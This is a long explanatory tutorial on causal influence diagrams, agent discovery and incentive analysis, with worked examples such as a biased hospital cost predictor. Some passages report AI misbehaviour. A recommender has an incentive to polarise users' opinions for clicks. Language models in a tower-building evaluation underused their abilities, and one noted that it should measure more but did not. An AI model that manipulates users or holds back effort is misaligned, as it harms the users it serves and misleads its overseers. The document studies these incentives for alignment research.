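Leaving out need would cause a different problem. Need affects both last year's claims and next year's costs, which is partly why claims help predict costs. Without it, the diagram would require an arrow from claims to costs to account for the correlation. That arrow would be false, because editing someone's claims record doesn't change what their care will cost. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reward modelling, where the diagram must include the person's preferences because they explain why separate pieces of feedback agree.

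*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives some rules for choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how someone could change it, since otherwise its arrows have no definite meaning. "Need" fails this test until the modeller specifies a measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. For example, "total cost" and "cost above $10,000" shouldn't both be variables, because no experiment could set the first to $5,000 and the second to "yes".

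The hospital's system is an example of supervised learning, where the decision is the prediction ŷ, the target is the label y, and the utility is minus the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. With squared error as the loss, the utility is U = −(y − ŷ)².

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of label. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of costing nothing next year and a 40% chance of costing $10,000. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average, $4,000. Under absolute error, the best prediction is zero, which has an expected error of $4,000, compared with $4,800 for a prediction of $4,000. Two systems that differ only in this loss have the same graph and the same target, but make different predictions for this patient.

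### When the target is a bad proxy

The hospital example is real. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial system that a large American teaching hospital used to select patients for a programme of this kind. The system predicted costs from insurance claims and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their ratings were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

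The researchers obtained the ratings of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients had 3.8. So a Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a white patient to get the same rating.

The system did well at its assigned task of predicting cost, as Black and white patients with the same rating went on to have similar costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, probably because they had worse access to care and doctors treated them differently. A system that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate their need.

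To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new predictors with the same inputs but different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

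Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a target that combined cost with health, on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given rating by 84%. A large improvement was likely, because the new target and the 84% figure measure illness in much the same way. The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. The true gap in need may therefore be larger than the study found. A better target also doesn't guarantee fair ratings, because predictions can be unfair even when the labels are fair.

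### Choices that change the answer

After finding the right target, a modeller still has to decide what counts as the decision. Training chooses the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all of its ratings together, so treating each rating as a separate decision wrongly implies that the system can change one patient's rating without affecting another's.

Suppose that 80 patients cost $5,000 each and 20 cost $10,000 each. If the system can tell the groups apart, its best ratings are $5,000 and $10,000. If it has only one adjustable number for everyone, minimizing squared error sets that number to the average, $6,000. If the smaller group's costs then rise to $15,000 each, the shared rating rises to $7,000, so the first group's rating goes up although nothing about those patients has changed. We can predict this from a diagram that treats the parameters as the decision, but not from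 one with separate decisions.

The information links also differ, since a single rating depends on one patient's claims, while the parameters depend on the entire training set. An option between these two is to treat the policy as the decision, which allows any rule from claims to ratings. This is a reasonable approximation for a large, flexible model trained on plenty of data, but it ignores the limits of a small model.

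The modeller must also decide whether the diagram describes training or deployment. In training, the labels come from old records, so the ratings can't affect them. Once the hospital uses the system, a high rating leads to extra care, which may prevent an emergency and lower the patient's costs. The deployment diagram therefore has a path rating → extra care → cost, which the training diagram lacks. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system trained on labels it can't affect keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on them, even if they do. So the modeller can use the training diagram to predict the ratings and the deployment diagram to predict their effects on patients. If the company later retrains the system on costs that the ratings have affected, neither diagram is enough on its own.

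The level of detail can even reverse a conclusion about safety. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility increases with the accuracy of its predictions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a modeller might reasonably mark only the critic as a decision-maker. In the resulting diagram, the state of the world and the reward do not lie on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, which suggests that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. This is wrong, because the system as a whole does influence the world to get reward.

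Kenton and colleagues give two correct diagrams of this system. The detailed one marks the actor and the critic as separate agents, each with its own utility. The coarse one has a single decision, the action, which affects the reward through the state. The coarse diagram immediately shows that the system gains by influencing the state. Reaching that conclusion from the detailed diagram requires a way to analyse the two agents' joint influence, which the single-agent theory does not provide.

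### The intentional stance

So far, the utility has come from the designers' description of how they trained the system. That description may be missing, or the system may have learned to pursue something else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed instead that we can treat something as having goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. A person playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming it is trying to win, without knowing anything about its code.

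Everitt and colleagues adopt the intentional stance for their diagrams, so they count a variable as a utility if treating it as one predicts what the system does, whether or not it corresponds to a physical quantity such as a number stored in the computer. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the hospital's system was built to predict cost, but someone who didn't know this could apply the stance to its ratings. They could predict the ratings equally well for both racial groups by assuming that the system rates patients by cost, but not by assuming that it rates them by illness.

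The stance is less useful when a system fails for reasons unrelated to its goal. Everitt and colleagues mention adversarial inputs designed to exploit a system's flaws, and systems with too little computing power to find the best action. The stance can also attribute goals to things that have none. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does exactly what it would do if it wanted to stop the water. Predicting what happens is therefore not enough to show that something has a goal. The predictions must also cover what would happen if the circumstances changed.

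### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Their main example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right (D). There is ice on the floor, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Heading right succeeds with probability

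pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and heading left succeeds with probability 0.3. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left, so that q = 0.1, these two probabilities swap. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25. A mouse that is after the cheese should therefore head left after either change, and right again after both.

To represent such changes, the method uses the extra variables that Hammond and colleagues add for probability tables and policies. It calls each one the mechanism of the variable it governs. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, p; the mechanism of U is the placement of the cheese, q; and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

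An experimenter can intervene on a mechanism by changing the ice or the cheese for many trials in a row, so the mouse has time to learn. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't adapt to it in advance.

The procedure starts by finding the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. This gives the ordinary arrows D → X → U, along with arrows into the mouse's policy from the mechanisms of X and U, because the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese.

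Next, the experimenter uses two tests to work out which of these variables the mouse cares about for its own sake. In the first, she cuts a variable off from everything it affects. If she hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The cheese, U, passes this test automatically because it affects nothing else in the model.

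In the second test, she cuts the decision off from its effects, for example by placing the mouse on a random square no matter what it chooses. If the mouse then stops adapting to where the cheese is, it was adapting because of what its choice would achieve. This test excludes variables that respond to a change for some other reason.

An arrow between two mechanisms is terminal if it passes both tests. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. For the mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither. When there are several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns them to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

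Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the process that trained it is. For most trained systems, then, an experiment that changes a mechanism requires retraining the system. A language model that adapts when its prompt describes the change could count as an agent without retraining.

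Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each group of connected decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, and every agent has a decision that affects its own utility.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the mechanisms are.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
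- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes.

The first assumption fails in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a robot share one utility, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also fails when two agents affect only each other's utilities, and in one such example the algorithm misses an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider the other assumptions more benign, but optimal choice in every situation is a demanding requirement for any system that learns from limited data. The algorithm could classify a system that adapts slowly or badly as a non-agent, like a rock. The paper analyzes its examples by considering what agents would do and doesn't report experiments on trained systems.

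The method catches mistakes even as a thought experiment. It labels both the actor and the critic as decision-makers, which avoids the error that Christiano pointed out. It also exposes a gap in the *Agent Incentives* paper's proposal to score a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the ordinary diagram, the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. But suppose engineers fitted the model to the clicks of past users, whose opinions the recommendations had already changed. Then a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and so would change the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an ordinary influence diagram only if no arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

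### How goal-directed is a system?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no test with a numerical measure. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so whether a model of a mouse contains an agent depends on which variables are labelled mechanisms. The new measure works in an ordinary causal Bayesian network. The modeller proposes a decision and a utility, and the measure is how much better this hypothesis predicts the decisions than random guessing does.

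Consider a simpler mouse that sees where the cheese is and heads towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. It then finds the policy in this set that best predicts the mouse, which here is simply "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is

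0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In general, the measure is

max E[Σ (ln π(d | observations) − ln(1/n))]

where the sum runs over the decisions d, n is the number of options for each decision, π ranges over the most random policies for each level of success, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour.

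Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. The researchers mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

If the modeller suspects that a variable matters but doesn't know how, the method can search over every utility that depends on it and keep the highest score. For the cheese, there are effectively only three options, which are wanting it, avoiding it and being indifferent to it. These scores can be used to compare possible target variables, but they are biased towards intermediate ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables blocks every path from the decisions to a target, the system scores at least as high for that set as for the target. The measure therefore can't show that the system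 wants the target for its own sake and the intermediate variables only as a means. The terminal arrows of Kenton and colleagues are meant to capture that distinction.

The researchers tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In one experiment, they scored optimal policies while enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to between 16.8 and 21.4 with more, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. When the method searched for a reward instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so the search found a narrower goal that predicted them better than the true one.

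They also mixed random actions into a policy. When only 10% of actions were random, the true reward scored 2.4, though the search still found a reward that scored 26.1. One likely reason for the low score is that the method assumes mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, while random steps are as likely near the cliff as anywhere else. A system that pursues its goal can therefore look almost aimless if its mistakes don't fit that assumption.

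The score also depends on the choice of variables. If the utility can depend on the actions themselves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility rewards exactly those actions. It would therefore be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The measure also covers only the situations that the system meets, so the rock in the pipe would get the maximum score of ln 10 if its size counted as a decision with ten options, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

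A low score can also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

For example, suppose random choices would produce a 14 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce an 18 cm one, and the model builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is then 3/4.

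They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers asked it in a separate task to find the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated every block's height that accurately. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random errors and distracting text, and doing all of this together.

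Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

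These results are better evidence about how to label the utility than about whether the models are lazy. The models' developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a diagram with tower height as the only utility leaves out part of what training rewarded. The method also assumes that models do their best on the small tasks. If a model holds back on those too, it will seem less capable and more goal-directed than it is.

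A later experiment shows how a second target can appear in behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as expected if it was aiming for the goal. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, which the goal square alone doesn't predict. The researchers argue that behaviour alone can't settle what a model is pursuing, and they also decoded rough maps of the grid from the model's internal activity. Its actions were broadly consistent with those maps, so some apparent mistakes may come from a wrong picture of the grid.

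### One system, several labellings

Even with perfect experiments, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only correctness, the blueprint remains the decision and the thermometer becomes the utility.

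They reply that labels have meaning only relative to the chosen variables, and that the three diagrams don't contradict each other. Someone did choose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and someone did choose a thermometer to get correct readings. The thermometer's mechanism also differs between the diagrams. If the blueprint is included, the mechanism describes how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. If the blueprint is left out, the mechanism describes which thermometers get made, and this does respond to a change in the temperature scale.

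Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the objection further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments could test whether it would settle for cream cheese, or for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Each experiment rules out some descriptions of the goal, but a finer one is always possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and that it reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

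This is a good argument against the idea that every system has one true utility. But it doesn't make all labellings equally good, because they can imply different results of an intervention. Suppose that free transport to clinics leads Black patients to get more treatment for the same illnesses, so that their costs rise. If the company retrains the hospital's system on the new costs, these patients' ratings will rise too, although they are no sicker. A diagram with cost as the target predicts this, unlike one with need as the target. It is harder to say how much behaviour can reveal about a system's goals in general, but here one experiment would be enough to reject the wrong target.

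## What does a diagram reveal about a system's incentives?

The arrows in a diagram with a decision, a utility and information links are enough to rule out some kinds of behaviour, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give tests for four properties of a variable. Two of them, value of information and value of control, are old ideas from decision analysis. Value of information is how much the best attainable utility rises if the system can observe the variable, and value of control is how much it rises if the system can set the variable. The other two were new and are closer to what the system will do. A response incentive is present when every optimal policy reacts to changes in the variable. An instrumental control incentive is present when the decision affects the utility through the variable. All four definitions assume that the system makes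 a single decision, and makes it optimally.

### Value of information

For example, an app might advise a user how much to eat. The user's activity level is high or low with equal probability, and the app scores 1 if its advice matches the level and 0 if it doesn't. The phone's step count matches the activity level 80% of the time. The phone estimates distance from the steps, and the estimate matches the step count 90% of the time. The diagram has a chain activity → steps → distance, arrows from activity and advice to the score, and information links from steps and distance to the advice.

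The best expected score depends on what the app can observe:

| What the app observes | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.74 |
| Steps | 0.8 |
| Steps and distance | 0.8 |
| Activity | 1 |

With distance alone, the app is right if both measurements are right or if their errors cancel out, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The value of information of a variable X is

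max E[U] with the link X → D − max E[U] without it

where D is the decision, U is the utility and each maximum is over all policies. Distance is therefore worth 0.24 to an app that observes nothing else, but it is worth nothing to an app that already has the step count. If the two disagree, the app should still follow the steps, because the distance estimate adds only its own errors. Activity would be worth 0.2 to an app with the step count.

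The graph alone shows that observing distance can't improve the decision here. An observation is requisite unless the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. Two kinds of path lead from distance to the score. The observed step count blocks distance ← steps ← activity → score, and the decision blocks distance → advice → score, so distance is not requisite. Steps are requisite because the path steps ← activity → score is open. To test a variable that the system can't observe, such as activity, we add an information link from it to the decision and apply the same test. This works only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the new link would create a cycle.

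Other observations can also make a variable useful. Suppose the step count is wrong exactly when the phone has a fault, which happens 20% of the time and is independent of activity. A report of the fault is useless on its own, but an app with both the report and the step count can always work out the activity level by reversing the count when there was a fault. The report is then worth 0.2. In the graph, steps are a collider between fault and activity, and observing them opens the path fault → steps ← activity → score.

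### Removing links

The first step in testing for response incentives and value of control is to delete the information link from every observation that isn't requisite. The resulting graph is called the minimal reduction. For the app, it has a link from steps to advice but none from distance.

Deleting these links doesn't lower the best attainable utility. If we give any optimal policy for the app the same distance every time, such as "far", whatever the true estimate is, its advice depends only on steps. Given the steps and the advice, the score is independent of distance, so advice that is best for a given step count when the estimate is "far" is also best when it is "near". The policy therefore remains optimal with the fixed distance.

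The graph test can safely delete several links at once, even though two observations can each be redundant only as long as the other remains. If the distance estimate always agreed with the step count, for example, the app could do without one of them, but losing both would reduce its score from 0.8 to 0.5. The test would still class steps as requisite and delete only distance, because it depends on the arrows and not on the numbers. In general, if a graph d-separates each of two observations from the utility given the other, it also d-separates the pair from the utility.

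### What "complete" means

A test that uses only a graph's arrows is sound if it rules out an incentive only when no set of probabilities that fits the graph would produce it. The test is complete if it rules out the incentive in every such case. So if a complete test doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one set of probabilities that fits the graph produces it, though that set may be nothing like the real one.

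The argument about deleting links shows that the value-of-information test is sound. To prove that the test is also complete, for every graph in which the observation is requisite, we have to find probabilities that make it valuable. The construction is like the faulty phone example, but with faults occurring half the time. The step count and the fault report are then each useless alone, but together they still reveal the activity level. Everitt and colleagues extend this to open paths with any number of colliders. They give each source on the path a random value of +1 or −1 and make each collider the product of its two neighbours. The system can then multiply all the observations together to recover the last source, which its decision has to match. If any observation is missing, the system can only guess.

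This construction is necessary because an open path shows only that the observation can help predict the utility, and an observation can do that without improving the decision. If the app also gets a bonus point whenever the user is active, whatever it advises, knowing about the bonus helps predict the score but never changes the best advice. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 missed this distinction.

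An incentive that the graph allows may also be absent across a wide range of realistic numbers. Suppose that 90% of users are active, and the step count is still right 80% of the time. Even if the count is low, the user is active with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The best policy is therefore to assume that everyone is active, which scores 0.9 without using the step count, so the count has no value. The same is true whenever more than 80% of users are active. The tests are therefore much better at ruling out an incentive than at showing that one exists.

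### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision. In the notation of structural causal models, this means D(x) ≠ D for some value x and some setting of the random inputs, where D(x) is the decision after do(X=x). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

The graph allows a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. In the app's diagram, steps and activity both have such a path. The app never observes activity, but a user who starts exercising changes the step count, which changes the advice. Distance has no such path once its link is removed.

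A variable can have a response incentive without having any value of information. Suppose the lawn controller sees whether it is raining, and clouds affect the lawn only by causing rain. Seeing the clouds as well wouldn't help the controller. But changing the clouds would change the rain, and therefore whether an optimal controller runs the sprinkler.

The proof that the test is sound uses the minimal reduction again. Some optimal policy depends only on requisite observations, and if no path leads from X to any of them, changing X can't change that policy's decisions. To prove that the test is complete, Everitt and colleagues reuse the construction with random signs, with X passing on one of the signs the system needs. Intervening to set X to zero erases this sign. The decisions can then no longer match the target better than chance, so at least some of them must have changed.

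A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable, so a trained system might respond to a variable even without one. For example, if two actions are equally good, the system could choose between them using any variable it observes, even though another optimal policy ignores that variable. Designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown instruction but not on someone's race, because an incentive there would make every optimal policy counterfactually unfair.

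### Value of control

The value of control of X is how much the system's maximum expected utility rises when it can choose the function that determines X as well as its own policy. That function can depend only on the causes X already has in the graph.

For an app that observes steps and distance, controlling activity is worth 0.2, because the app could fix everyone's activity level at "high" and always give the matching advice. Controlling the step count is also worth 0.2, because the app could make the count match activity perfectly, in effect repairing its sensor. Controlling distance is worth nothing.

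Control of X can be valuable exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. The original graph has a path distance → advice → score, so the deletion changes the answer here. If the reduction has no such path, a policy that ignores the deleted links is still optimal after any change to X, and X can't affect its score. If there is a path, we can choose numbers that make control valuable. When the path avoids the decision, every variable on it can copy the one before, with X normally 0, so setting X to 1 raises the utility by 1. When the path runs through the decision, X can normally hide a sign the system needs, so controlling X lets the system restore it.

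### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control covers powers that the system doesn't have. An instrumental control incentive takes into account what the decision can affect. The definition uses a nested counterfactual like the one for the lawn, in which the sprinkler stayed off but the grass was as healthy as if it had been on. Let X(d) be the value that X would take under some alternative decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

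E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the system observes, with the actual decision left in place everywhere else.

A hypothetical website shows a user either political or apolitical posts and scores 1 for a click. The user clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.5. Political posts polarise the user, who then clicks on them with probability 0.7. A user who had stayed moderate would click on them with probability 0.4. The diagram has the paths posts → opinion → clicks and posts → clicks.

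The optimal policy is to show political posts, which gives an expected utility of 0.7. To test for an incentive on opinion, we first run the model with apolitical posts and record the user's opinion, which is moderate. We then run it with political posts but hold the user's opinion at moderate, and the expected utility is 0.4. Because the two utilities differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

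Switching from apolitical to political posts raises clicks by 0.2 overall. The change in the user's opinion contributes 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the posts themselves contribute 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If the posts could not polarise the user, the website would get more clicks from apolitical ones.

The definition doesn't require the influence to be decisive, or even helpful. If moderate users clicked on political posts with probability 0.6, the website would show them political posts regardless, but the incentive would remain because 0.7 ≠ 0.6. If the probability were 0.9, polarising the user would reduce clicks, but political posts would still be the better choice, at 0.7 against 0.5, and the definition would still count an incentive on opinion. Read more literally, the term means that part of the decision's effect on the utility passes through the variable.

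An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If the decision doesn't affect X, then X(d), the value X would have under decision d, is the same as X, and if X doesn't affect the utility, replacing X with X(d) makes no difference. Conversely, if there is such a path, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every later variable on the path copies the one before. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, and replacing X with its value under the decision 0 reduces the utility to 0.

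Every graph that allows this incentive on a variable also allows the variable to have value of control, but for some choices of numbers the variable has the incentive without the value of control. If apolitical posts get clicks with probability 0.5 whatever the user thinks, the website can't raise the probability of a click above 0.7 even with direct control over opinions. That control is worth nothing because the website's posts already produce the opinion that gets the most clicks.

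The instrumental control incentive also excludes side effects. If political posts keep the user awake but lost sleep has no effect on clicks, there is no such incentive on sleep, even though the website harms it. Carey therefore defines a separate "impact incentive", which covers what a system affects whether or not the effect helps its score.

### Comparing the four

Value of information and value of control can greatly overstate what a system will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns, even if it has no way to do so. Likewise, a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but can't respond to it.

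They also give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. Putting the lecture online affects the results both directly and by changing attendance, which also depends on illness and on the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and the reviews of a recent paper, but not who will be ill. Applying the four tests to this diagram gives the following possibilities:

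| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illness | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attendance | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paper reviews | No | No | No | No |

The lecturer would like to know about illness and prevent it but can't do either, so neither of the two newer incentives applies to illness. Value of information isn't defined for attendance because attendance depends on the decision.

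### Why the arrows must be causal

Two models can predict the same outcomes under every policy even though their diagrams show different incentives. Let the decision D be 0 or 1, and let W always equal D. In one model, U = W + D, so the graph has arrows D → W, D → U and W → U. In the other, U = 2D, so there is no arrow from W to U. Both models give W = 0 and U = 0 when D is 0, and W = 1 and U = 2 when D is 1.

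The best decision in both models is D = 1. In the first, replacing W by the value it would have had under D = 0 lowers the utility from 2 to 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on W. In the second, the same replacement leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no such incentive. If D is a website's choice of posts, W is the user's opinion and U is the number of clicks, then the website gains by changing opinions in the first model but not in the second. Records of posts, opinions and clicks can't show which model is correct, because opinion always changes with the posts. Someone would have to change the posts while holding opinions fixed, or vice versa.

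Everitt and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of diagrams. Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition, which requires causal arrows only where the decision has effects, so the condition isn't enough for analysing incentives.

Response incentives have the same problem. The app's numbers would fit equally well if we reversed the arrow between activity and steps, since either variable matches the other 80% of the time. But then no directed path would lead from activity to the advice, and the diagram would wrongly rule out a response to the user's activity. Value of information is the exception because it depends only on probabilities, not on the effects of interventions, so the step count has the same value in both versions of the diagram.

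### Several decisions

Many systems make a series of decisions. We can treat the choice of a complete policy as one decision, as in the previous sections, but this removes the information links that three of the four tests rely on. If we model the decisions separately, the value of an observation depends on what the system does later and what it remembers.

A system has perfect recall if it remembers all its earlier decisions and observations whenever it makes a new decision. *Solubility* is a weaker condition, which allows a system to forget anything that no longer matters. A diagram is soluble if we can order its decisions so that the best rule for each one doesn't depend on which rules the system followed earlier. For example, a system that sets the heating in the morning and the sprinkler in the afternoon can forget the indoor temperature if it has nothing to do with the lawn. We can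 solve a soluble diagram by working backwards from the last decision.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, prove that a version of the single-decision test is complete for these diagrams. It deletes links that aren't requisite one at a time and rechecks the graph after each deletion. Suppose that a morning program reads the weather forecast and decides what to write in a log. An afternoon program then reads both the forecast and the log and decides whether to water the lawn. At first, the forecast seems relevant to the morning program, whose decision can affect the lawn through the log. But the afternoon program has the forecast already, so the log tells it nothing new. Once we delete the link from the log, the morning decision no longer affects the lawn, and its own link from the forecast can go too.

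Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the order of deletion doesn't matter and that every deleted link has no value. The new result is that every remaining link from a variable that isn't a decision has positive value for some set of probabilities.

The single-decision construction can't prove this, because the system may be able to use the information in a later decision instead. Suppose a fair coin shows 1 or 2, and two face-down cards, numbered 1 and 2, are each red or black with equal probability. A system first turns over one of the cards. It then sees the coin and the upturned card, and names one of the cards. If it scores a point for naming the card whose number is on the coin, it doesn't need to see the coin before turning over a card, because it will see the coin before naming one.

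van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second task. In the card game, the system must also state the colour of the card it names, and it gets another point if the colour is right. If it sees the coin in time, it turns over the matching card and scores 2. If it doesn't, it turns over the wrong card half the time, and its best option is then to name the right card and guess the colour, for an average of 1.5. Its overall average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25. With more decisions, the proof attaches a task like this to every information link that the relevant paths use, and then works backwards to show that each decision has to pass on what it observed.

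Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the result to a system that receives suggestions from a person about what to do. All the links from the suggestions remain, so the suggestions can have value for every decision. The same is true in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person's actions also change the environment. This supports the claim that such a system can benefit from learning from the person, though it doesn't show that it will for any particular set of numbers. They left the other three concepts, in diagrams with several decisions, to future work.

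### When the system forgets

The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. If a system has to choose the same option twice, the graph test would class its first choice as requisite for the second. But the system can plan to choose "left" both times, so it doesn't need to remember its first choice.

In other cases the memory is essential. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a system that sees a fair coin when it makes its first decision and has to match the coin with its second, when it can no longer see it. If the system can see its first decision when it makes the second, it can copy the coin the first time, copy that decision the second time, and score 1 every time. Otherwise it scores 0.5 on average. This diagram is not soluble, because the best rule for the second decision depends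 on the rule the system used for the first. If the first decision was the opposite of the coin, the second should reverse it.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), which studies decision problems drawn as trees, distinguishes ordinary forgetting from *absentmindedness*, where a decision-maker can face a choice that it can't tell apart from one it has already made in the same course of events. The influence diagrams here have a separate variable for each decision, so only ordinary forgetting can occur in them.

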